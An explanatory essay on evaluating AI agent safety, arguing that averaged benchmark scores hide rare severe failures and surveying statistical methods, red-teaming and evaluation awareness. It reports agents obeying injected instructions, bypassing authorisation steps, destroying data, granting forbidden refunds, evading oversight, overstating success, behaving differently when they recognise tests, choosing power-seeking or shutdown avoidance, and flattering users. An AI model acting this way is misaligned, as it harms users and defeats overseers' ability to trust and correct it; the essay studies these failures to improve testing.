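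Llama 4 Maverick obeyed the hidden instructions in 42% of InjecAgent cases but broke the rules in only 16% of ODCV-Bench runs. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 2% and 67%. Averaging the two benchmarks gives Llama a failure rate of 29% and Grok about 35%, which makes it look as if they have similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same 6% failure rate on AgentHarm, but Claude broke the rules in 12% of ODCV-Bench runs and Gemini in 45%, a gap well outside the margin of error.

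The paper's main, stronger claim is that the four benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance. It measures agreement with Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all the rankings match and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The researchers found 0.10 (p = 0.94). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it covers the 11 models with complete results, and ten of them had a failure rate of exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranked them.

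The AgentDojo results also need checking. Attacks supposedly succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which resisted every attack in InjecAgent. They succeeded least often against Grok 4.20, which did worst of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks. Li and colleagues explain that very capable agents follow every instruction they read, and they point out that four of AgentDojo's five test environments ranked the models similarly. But those rankings would be just as similar if the scale had been reversed by mistake. If it were corrected, Grok would be the least safe model on all four benchmarks. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench would still give conflicting results for Claude and Gemini, which is enough to show that one safety score can't substitute for another.

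### Pooling unlike tasks

An average over many kinds of task can also be far from the rate for any one of them. Among the 17 models in Soni's test that didn't call tools indiscriminately, the median rate of ignoring a tool's result was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Averaging the two gives about 6.5%, roughly half the finance rate and nine times the cybersecurity rate. Soni cautions that the difference may come from the invented values as much as from the subject, since a false share price can conflict with prices the model learned in training.

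The remaining 250 tasks needed no tool, so the right behaviour was to answer directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B had similar scores on the tasks that required a tool, 62.6% and 65.3%, but they scored 8.9% and 95.2% on the tasks that did not, because the Llama model called a tool anyway 78% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the Llama model, scored 89 points higher than it on these tasks. An unnecessary lookup is usually harmless, but unnecessary calls could be harmful in an agent whose tools send emails or move money.

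Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, applied the same kind of breakdown to agents that keep notes between sessions. They wrote 24 scripted episodes for each of five risks: relying on an outdated fact, wrongly resolving a conflict between two facts, disclosing information in a context where it doesn't belong, reusing information the user had revoked, and forgetting a constraint such as "do not send". They ran the episodes on five small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the 24 episodes each model passed for each risk.

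| Model | Outdated fact | Conflict | Disclosure | Revoked information | Constraint | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 24 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 | 18 | 3 | 19 | 22 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 20 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 73% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 18 | 19 | 10 | 21 | 21 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | 18 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 65% |

The smallest model respected every constraint but passed only one of the 24 disclosure episodes. Its reported average was 77.5%, although it passed only 59% of episodes overall, probably because the average gives partial credit for each check passed within an episode. The abstract says that a model with a 78% average may still leak data in 4% of episodes, but in the results, 4% is the share of disclosure episodes that the model passed. It didn't necessarily leak data in the other 23, because the standard scoring also fails an agent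 that refuses to act, even when refusing is the safe response.

The results don't show that any of these models is safer than another on a particular risk. Phi-3.5-mini passed 10 disclosure episodes and the smallest model passed 1, a difference with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004. But comparing every pair of models on every risk makes 50 comparisons, and two or three of those would normally fall below 0.05 by chance. After the Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of comparisons, the smallest p-value was 0.22, so none of the differences between models was statistically significant. The difference within the smallest model, between 1 pass on disclosure and 24 on another risk, is much too large to be chance, although disclosure episodes were the hardest for every model. The data therefore justify reporting each risk separately.

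### One attempt per task

Many benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task and average the results. An agent with a 60% average might solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and never solve the other 40. Another might have a 60% chance of solving each task, and would solve only about 22 of the 100 three times in a row. Both agents would have the same expected score, whether the benchmark averaged one attempt per task or three. Keeping the results of repeated attempts at each task would show the difference.

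Kamiński and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 succeeded in 53.6% of single attempts and Gemma 4 31B in 45.3%, but the two models solved almost the same share of tasks in all three attempts (42.4% and 42.5%). MiniMax's eight-point lead came from tasks that it solved only some of the time. The two models are therefore about equally useful to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result.

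Three attempts are enough to reveal this kind of inconsistency, but not a failure as rare as agent B's. If B had its usual 1-in-5,000 chance of destroying data in each attempt, three attempts at a task would reveal the problem 0.06% of the time.

### Grading the answer and ignoring the actions

The remaining problem is what the grader checks. Suppose a database lookup fails for two agents, and one reports the failure while the other invents a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many tool-use benchmarks score them equally because neither gives the correct answer. Equal scores can also hide differences between successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking the rules, for instance by bypassing an authorisation step. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent completed the task gives it full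 marks.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the deleted customer records described earlier. A coding agent that deletes an entire Git branch, a separate line of work in a code repository, gets the same score of zero as one that makes a syntax error.

To find failures that scores miss, researchers examined transcripts from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline while a language model plays the customer. In 13 of the tasks, the customer pushes for something that the airline's policy forbids. The researchers used language models to search the transcripts for sessions in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on succeeding in all five attempts at a task, but GPT-4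 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The factor of four is approximate because there were only 13 tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

The transcripts also showed that the scores were wrong. Half of the benchmark's 50 tasks had faults, such as an answer key that contradicted the written policy. Excluding those tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

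The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found other information that a pass rate leaves out. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) covers 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. These attempts count as failures in a pass rate, although they are weak evidence about whether the agent has the skill. AISI also warns that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. Its case study focused on refusals, giving up and failures to use tools, so it is better evidence for reading transcripts in general than for that warning.

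An evaluation that asks an agent about safety can mislead for a similar reason. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) described risky actions to nine models that are now old, and the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When the same models had to act in those situations, none behaved completely safely in more than 26% of cases. The researchers built the test from situations in which agents had already done something risky, so the 26% figure doesn't show how often agents behave safely in ordinary use. The gap between the two results does show that a high score on questions about safety is poor evidence of how an agent will act.

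One solution is to grade what an agent does. Kamiński and colleagues ignored the wording of the final answer and checked whether the agent had produced the required effects. They did this because human reviewers found only 79% of the reference answers fully correct, so matching answers would have wrongly failed about one task in five. But this method detects damage only if someone has listed it in advance as a minefield, and a task may have no minefields. The scoring also allows extra tool calls, so an agent that did the job and also tried to delete something unlisted could still pass. The benchmark runs agents against recorded tool responses, and a call that isn't in the recording returns an error, so an attempt to destroy data might look like a harmless mistake.

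Kirgis and colleagues argue that transcripts would still be necessary even with better benchmarks. Nobody can anticipate everything a capable agent will do over a long task, so some failures will be found only when someone looks at what happened. The relevant behaviour may not appear in the final output. In AgentLeak, Li and colleagues' benchmark for groups of cooperating agents, checking only the outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations.

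Reading transcripts also introduces errors, because there are usually too many for people to read and language models read most of them. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty. Human reviewers agreed on 23 of these and found 2 that it had missed. This balance is acceptable when looking for rare disasters, because a person checking the flagged cases can quickly dismiss 12 false alarms but won't see a case of destroyed data that the model missed. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend that a search for rare, serious events aim above all to miss as few as possible.

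### When an average is enough

None of this makes averages useless. For a choice between two agents, the quantity that matters is often the expected cost of their failures:

$$\text{expected cost per session} = \sum_k w_k \sum_j p_{kj}\, c_j$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of real sessions that involve task type $k$, $p_{kj}$ is the chance that the agent fails in way $j$ on such a task, and $c_j$ is the harm done by that failure. An average test score ranks agents correctly by this measure if the test has the same mix of task types as real use and each failure lowers the score in proportion to its harm. A plain pass rate meets the second condition if all failures do about the same harm. A tool that suggests spelling corrections is a reasonable example, because nearly every bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

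The 10-point scale is too narrow to reflect how much the failures of agents A and B differ in severity. A data loss can take at most 8.9 points from B's score, as much as nine sessions that are each slightly worse than usual. For the two agents' averages to be equal, each data loss would have to score about 1,670 points below an ordinary session. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that only two adjusted their scores for severity. Weighting also has no effect if the failure doesn't occur during testing. If neither agent destroys any data, their averages stay at 8.6 and 8.9 however heavily the developer penalises a loss.

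The mix of tasks can matter almost as much as the costs. Across the 24 models that Kamiński and colleagues tested, the average score was 39% on tasks needing one or two tool calls in sequence and 13% on tasks needing five or more. A company whose work is 80% short tasks and 20% long ones should expect an average score of about 34% from these models. If the proportions were reversed, it should expect about 18%.

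*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical engineering fields set specific target probabilities for catastrophic failures. A developer could compare B's failure rate of 1 in 5,000 with such a target, but not an average score of 8.9.

### The case for averages

People have good reason to rely on averages, which are hard to distort by accident and often rank models the same way when the test changes. When Kamiński and colleagues removed 104 tasks with faulty references, every model's score rose by about six points and their order stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Ndzomga of eight agent benchmarks, in which rankings remained stable even when the software around the models changed.

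An average over a fixed set of tasks gives a team much less freedom to choose the result it wants than individual transcripts do. Someone selecting from the transcripts of 54,000 runs could find one that makes almost any agent look dangerous, or hundreds that make it look careful. Splitting results into small groups also makes selective reporting easier, as shown by the difference on disclosure that disappeared after correction.

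But an average is stable partly because rare events hardly affect it. If B destroyed data ten times as often as it does, in 1 of every 500 sessions, its average would still be 8.88. Methods that reduce the amount of testing while preserving the ranking can make rare failures even harder to detect. The method in Ndzomga's study keeps only the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts, because those tasks separate the models best. It would remove a task that agents nearly always complete but in which they destroy data once in 5,000 attempts.

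Averages also don't prevent selective reporting, because a developer can still choose which benchmark to report. Gemini 3.1 Pro's developer could truthfully say that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm and leave out its ODCV-Bench score.

Transcripts can provide counts as well as anecdotes. A team can define a severe failure before testing, search every transcript for it, and report the number found alongside the number searched. The figure of 75 destructive runs out of 8,496 is one such count, and other researchers can compare it with their own as they compare averages. Even one confirmed case proves that the agent can destroy data, though estimating how often it does so takes many more sessions.

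## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

Agent B destroys data in 1 of every 5,000 sessions. If a developer tests it on 2,000 sessions, the chance of seeing no data loss is $(1 - 1/5000)^{2000}$, or 67%. Agent A, whose rate is 1 in 50,000, would pass the same test 96% of the time. A clean result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely from A as from B. If an unlabelled agent was equally likely to be A or B before the test, a clean result raises the chance that it is A to 59%.

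### What a clean run can establish

Seeing no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $p$ and the sessions are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\log(1-p) \approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Any rate above $3/n$ would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below the limit also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

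For 2,000 clean sessions, the limit is 0.15%, or 1 in 667, more than seven times agent B's actual rate. At a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 data losses daily. The developer needs about 15,000 clean sessions to bring the limit down to 1 in 5,000.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent will average less than one failure in N sessions, testers need about 3N test sessions without a failure. If the agent is used in a million sessions a day, showing that it will average less than one failure a day takes about three million such tests, which is more than is practical to run before release.

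Requiring zero failures also rejects some good agents. Agent A's failure rate is a tenth of the limit, yet it has a 26% chance of destroying data at least once in 15,000 sessions. A larger test that allows one or two failures would pass A more often and be just as strict with B. Each row of the table gives a test that establishes a limit of 1 in 5,000.

| Failures allowed | Sessions needed | Chance that B passes | Chance that A passes |
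|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 5% | 97% |

The developer has to pick a row before testing starts. Extending the test to 23,700 sessions after finding one failure in the first 15,000 gives agent B a second chance and raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Twenty versions of the same session

The $n$ in these formulas counts independent sessions, and test sessions often aren't independent. Writing 100 scenarios and making 20 variants of each, by changing names, file types and wording, takes less work than writing 2,000 scenarios. If an agent destroys data in every variant of certain scenarios and in no variant of the others, the 2,000 sessions amount to 100 independent observations. A run with no failures then puts an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. If 1 scenario in 5,000 triggers the failure, the test will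 miss it 98% of the time.

Usually only a share $f$ of a dangerous scenario's variants would fail. Testing twenty variants therefore exposes a dangerous scenario with probability $d = 1-(1-f)^{20}$. If no test fails, the upper limit on the share of dangerous scenarios is $3/(100d)$. Multiplying this by $f$ gives the upper limit on the overall failure rate.

| Share of variants that fail in a dangerous scenario | Limit after 2,000 clean sessions | Equivalent independent sessions |
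|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 100 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 200 |
| 10% | 0.34% | 880 |
| Close to 0% | 0.15% | 2,000 |

A developer can't know $f$ for a failure that has never occurred in testing. The cautious choice is to count scenarios.

Anthropic had a version of this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the model's system card (the developer's published report on its testing). One set of tests for extreme misconduct consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios. In all three, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Because the variants were so alike, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the tests where it didn't write this, and chose not to report the full results. Even if the model had not recognised any of the tests, three independent observations without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence,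 that the failure rate is at most 63%.

### When the judge makes more errors than the agent

So far every failure has been easy to spot, but language models read most transcripts, and they make mistakes. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 of agent B's transcripts, and that it catches 90% of real data losses and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
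| Data destroyed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No data destroyed | 500 | 99,480 | 99,980 |

The judge classifies 99.5% of the sessions correctly, but only 18 of the 518 sessions it flags (3.5%) are data losses. Harmless sessions outnumber data losses by 5,000 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more flags than the losses do.

Raw flag counts are therefore almost useless for comparing agents. Over 100,000 sessions, Agent A would destroy data twice and draw about 502 flags, while B would draw about 518. Chance would typically move the difference between two such counts by about 32, so the developer would see no sign that B destroys data ten times as often.

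Even a run of 15,000 sessions with no failures would produce about 75 flags, and someone has to dismiss each of them before calling the run clean. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run becomes $3/(0.9n)$, and the number of sessions needed rises from 15,000 to about 16,700. That increase is modest, but it depends on the 90% being right. Measuring the catch rate requires known data losses, which are scarce. A judge that caught 18 out of 20 could have a true catch rate as low as 72%, which would raise the requirement to about 21,000 sessions. Losses that the developer stages may also be more obvious than real ones.

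A second judge with the same error rates would reduce the 518 flags to about 19, of which 16 would be real, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. But two judges built on similar language models probably share many mistakes. For data loss, a better second check is a program that compares the database before and after the session. A misleading transcript can't affect its result, but the program finds only the damage its author listed.

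### Forecasting beyond the end of the test

A test session without a failure looks the same whether the agent had a 1 in 10 chance of failing or a 1 in 10 billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) recovers some of the missing information by measuring a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces a given behaviour when it answers that prompt once. If the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 1%, the model will usually pass the test. But a deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably include riskier ones, and it may be possible to estimate how much riskier from the elicitation probabilities measured in testing.

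Their method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

with natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores can never lead to a probability above 100%. Next, let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The researchers assume that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

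$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes, and for one of these, the Gumbel, the relationship is a straight line. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test.

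To forecast for $n$ prompts, let $Q$ be the score that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q) = 1/n$, so

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper's version of the second equation has $\log n - b$, which is a sign error. Converting the score back gives the elicitation probability, $e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

Suppose, for example, that the top 1 in 100 prompts reaches an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 1%. The line through these two points has $a = -5.68$ and $b = -15.58$.

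| Prompts | Elicitation probability | $-\log p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt should therefore produce the behaviour about one time in eight. With the sign error, the same calculation would give 99%.

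The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. It would be 4% if the top 1 in 1,000 had reached 0.5% instead of 1%, and 29% if it had reached 2%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it somewhat more stable, but as the researchers acknowledge, a different random set of test prompts can still change the forecast a lot.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. The researchers measured the probability that each of four Claude models, two of them base models without further training, would give a particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, including those of the many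 low-risk requests.

The straight-line method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. The straight-line method forecast too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. This difference may matter more than the average error, since an underestimate makes a dangerous model look safe.

Although the typical error was 50-fold, 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer making one forecast about one model would not know which group it belonged to.

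The straight line had a bigger advantage in forecasting how common dangerous prompts are, meaning those above a chosen elicitation probability. When the test contained fewer than one such prompt on average, the straight line's error with 1,000 test prompts was 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.04 for the log-normal method. The log-normal method's error was lower, at 3.31, with only 100 test prompts, so more data from ordinary prompts evidently didn't help it describe the extreme ones.

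The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer anywhere in a deployment. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, this is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky. For instance, if each of 100,000 prompts had a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there would be an 86% chance of at least one. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half the error of the log-normal method.

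One experiment came closer to testing agents. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, each giving a model a particular job and personality, and measured how often each prompt led the model to choose an option such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice, the straight-line method was off by 5 percentage points on average and the log-normal by 12. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the cases a developer would most need to forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points. All the questions were multiple-choice, and Tang and colleagues' results on risk knowledge, described earlier, give reason to doubt that such answers predict what an agent does with its tools.

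The computation required is a bigger obstacle for agents. Computing a model's probability of giving one exact answer takes a single pass through the network. For an agent that may take dozens of steps, each depending on what its tools return, the practical way to estimate the probability of data loss is to repeat the task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 sessions, more than six times as many as the clean run that puts an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on agent B's rate. If B's risk were 1 in 5,000 on every task, about 980 of the tasks would show no failure and most of the other 20 would show exactly one. The ten highest scores would be nearly all equal, so a line fitted to them would be meaningless. The developer could instead estimate the rate directly by dividing the roughly 20 data losses by the 100,000 sessions.

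The method is more promising when some tasks are much riskier than others. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by repeating only the prompts that might still make the top ten. They tested repeated sampling without this early stopping on 10,000 prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

### Probabilities too small to sample

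*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies much rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton generate random inputs by a fixed rule, such as stringing together random English words, and ask how often a small language model will choose a particular next token (the unit of text it produces). They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They tested methods of estimating these probabilities with only 65,536 runs each, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the events even once.

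Two of their methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then gives each hit a weight that corrects for the alteration:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the input under the original distribution}}{\text{probability under the altered one}}$$

If a certain phrase always triggers the event and appears in one input out of a million, the tester can sample from a distribution in which half the inputs contain it. Half the samples then trigger the event, and each of these has a weight of 1 in 500,000. The weighted average is 1 in a million, so the tester can estimate the failure rate from a search that targets failures.

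Importance sampling usually gives an estimate of zero if its search finds no triggering input. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a statistical model to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often they would cross into the region that produces the event. One version splits each set of values into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

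The comparison used a score that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate of a tenth of the true probability and 1.4 points for an estimate of ten times the true probability. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a correction fitted to the true probabilities. A developer facing an unknown failure would not have the true probabilities needed to fit this correction.

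*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces that score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. It also proposes a new estimator that reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. If an event lies beyond six successive thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the event's probability is about one in a million, but no step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The estimator applies this method to the network's internal values, so it rarely returns zero.

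When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, the new method did better than the earlier recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates are much worse, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer trying to avoid a disaster might therefore reasonably choose the less accurate method.

Both studies used models with at most four layers, far smaller than any commercial agent, and an event that consists of a single token. Their importance sampling also requires knowing the probability of each input, which nobody can calculate for future user messages. So far, the methods give better estimates for toy problems, but developers can't use them to produce a number for a release decision about agent B.

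### Searching for failures on purpose

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave, without trying to represent ordinary use. This can be a far more efficient way to find a failure. A tester who suspects that agent B mishandles shared folders can write 500 awkward tasks that involve them and might see three data losses in a day.

Three losses in 500 is a failure rate of 0.6%, but only on tasks chosen for being dangerous. The rate in use could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million, depending on how often users create such situations. Importance sampling would correct for this if the tester knew how much more common the situation was in the test than in use. A developer can sometimes estimate that from old sessions, but usually has no data for estimating it when a search program has assembled the prompt word by word. Jones and colleagues point out that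 such a search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in deployment.

A red team can also miss common behaviour by searching in the wrong place. If it spends a month on malicious requests, it may never discover that the model causes damage when politely asked to tidy a folder. A search that finds no failures is some evidence of safety, but no formula like $3/n$ converts the number of attempts into an upper limit on the failure rate.

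Forecasting can help direct the search. Jones and colleagues had a cheap model and an expensive one write attack prompts, and used small trials of each to forecast which would find the riskier prompt on the same budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

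A developer can also use a discovered failure to check a repair. If the corrected agent runs the same dangerous task 300 times without failing, its failure rate on that task is below 1% with 95% confidence. Closely related tasks need their own runs, because the correction may not carry over to them.

### Whether test sessions resemble real ones

Every limit and forecast for ordinary use depends on the test sessions resembling the sessions users will create. Jones and colleagues assume this outright. In their experiments, they use different numbers of prompts for testing and deployment but draw both sets from the same source, and they leave shifts in the kind of prompt to later work.

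Even a large test can miss a rare failure if the test sessions differ slightly from real use. Suppose agent B destroys data only when a project uses a shared network drive, which happens in 1% of real sessions but 0.1% of test sessions. B's failure rate in the test is then 1 in 50,000. It would pass the 15,000-session test 74% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if the test matched real use, and the developer would report a limit of 1 in 5,000 with unjustified confidence.

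Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable production situations. All six behaved less safely in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, a model that thinks a safety test is measuring persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise respect. Such a test would overestimate the failure rate, and a developer who relied on it might reject the safer of two agents.

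The obvious remedy is to measure behaviour in real sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use of coding agents. Severe cases of evading oversight, such as merging code without permission, and severe cases of overstating success each occurred in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. This collection is still too small to rule out much rarer failures. If none of the 8,600 sessions involved data loss, for example, that would show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 2,900.

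Real sessions come from models already in use. They can show what users ask for, and a developer can replay those requests with a new model, but a replay can't show how users would have reacted to the new model's actions. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using live prompts. This would catch changes in what people ask, but by then users are exposed to any failures that testing before release missed.

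### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. It creates a mismatch between the two that more realistic-looking prompts may not remove. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, but at other times the suspicion shows up only in its internal activity.

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognised a test without writing so. It used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short text descriptions. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model puts the tested model through difficult scenarios. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, the researchers found unwritten recognition in about 29% of the separate conversations. The share depends greatly on the unit counted, since only 7.6% of individual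 turns showed any recognition, written or not, while a majority of complete investigations did, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

In 465 transcripts of real internal coding work, about 0.3% of turns showed such signs. Real work is mostly less dramatic than an audit, and Anthropic warns that false suspicions might be more common in high-stakes real sessions. Still, the gap suggests the model often had some basis for telling audits from ordinary work.

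If a model recognised a random 29% of test sessions and never failed in those, 15,000 sessions would count as about 10,650, and running 21,000 would make up the loss. But recognition was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, great autonomy with high stakes, or discovering something unethical during a routine task. A severe failure is most likely to matter in situations like these, so the sessions that should provide the best evidence may provide the least.

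Recognising a test does not affect the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. To check whether it does, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in an earlier version of the model and repeated the audits. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through going along with users' harmful requests, but stayed below the level of two previous Claude models tested without suppression. Deception and power-seeking changed little. This is mildly reassuring about the behaviours the audits measured, though suppression may have removed only part of the awareness.

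*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43% for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, taken from that model's card. This is not comparable with the 29%, because a transcript counts towards the 43% only if a judge model concludes that the tested model treated the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". On the same measure, Opus 5.5 scored 36%, Mythos 5.1 35% and Opus 5 32%. cheema objects that the card does not estimate whether the affected choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a developer can't correct a failure rate to account for those choices.

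Other evaluators have had the same problem. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named two outside testing organisations, Apollo and METR, in its reasoning while Apollo was testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Some direct evidence shows how much a model's recognition of a test can change a measured rate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

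Hsu and Arnesen found, by contrast, that telling models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured shifted the models' results substantially in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, because the line peralice added also revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour.

If recognising a test reduced agent B's failure rate by the same factor as in Fable 5.2's case, B would destroy data about once in 24,000 test sessions. It would pass the 15,000-session test 54% of the time, while still destroying data once in 5,000 sessions of real use.

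Failures that occur when a model recognises a test are harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently justified harmful actions by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people affected were part of a simulation. It also frequently took such actions in situations where it said, when asked directly, that they would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested can do the same thing to real users.

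## Two releases where the scores looked good

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of a model that did well in testing and then behaved badly in use. OpenAI's model flattered its users. Anthropic's agent behaved better than its predecessors on average, but in rare cases it took reckless actions inside the company's own systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

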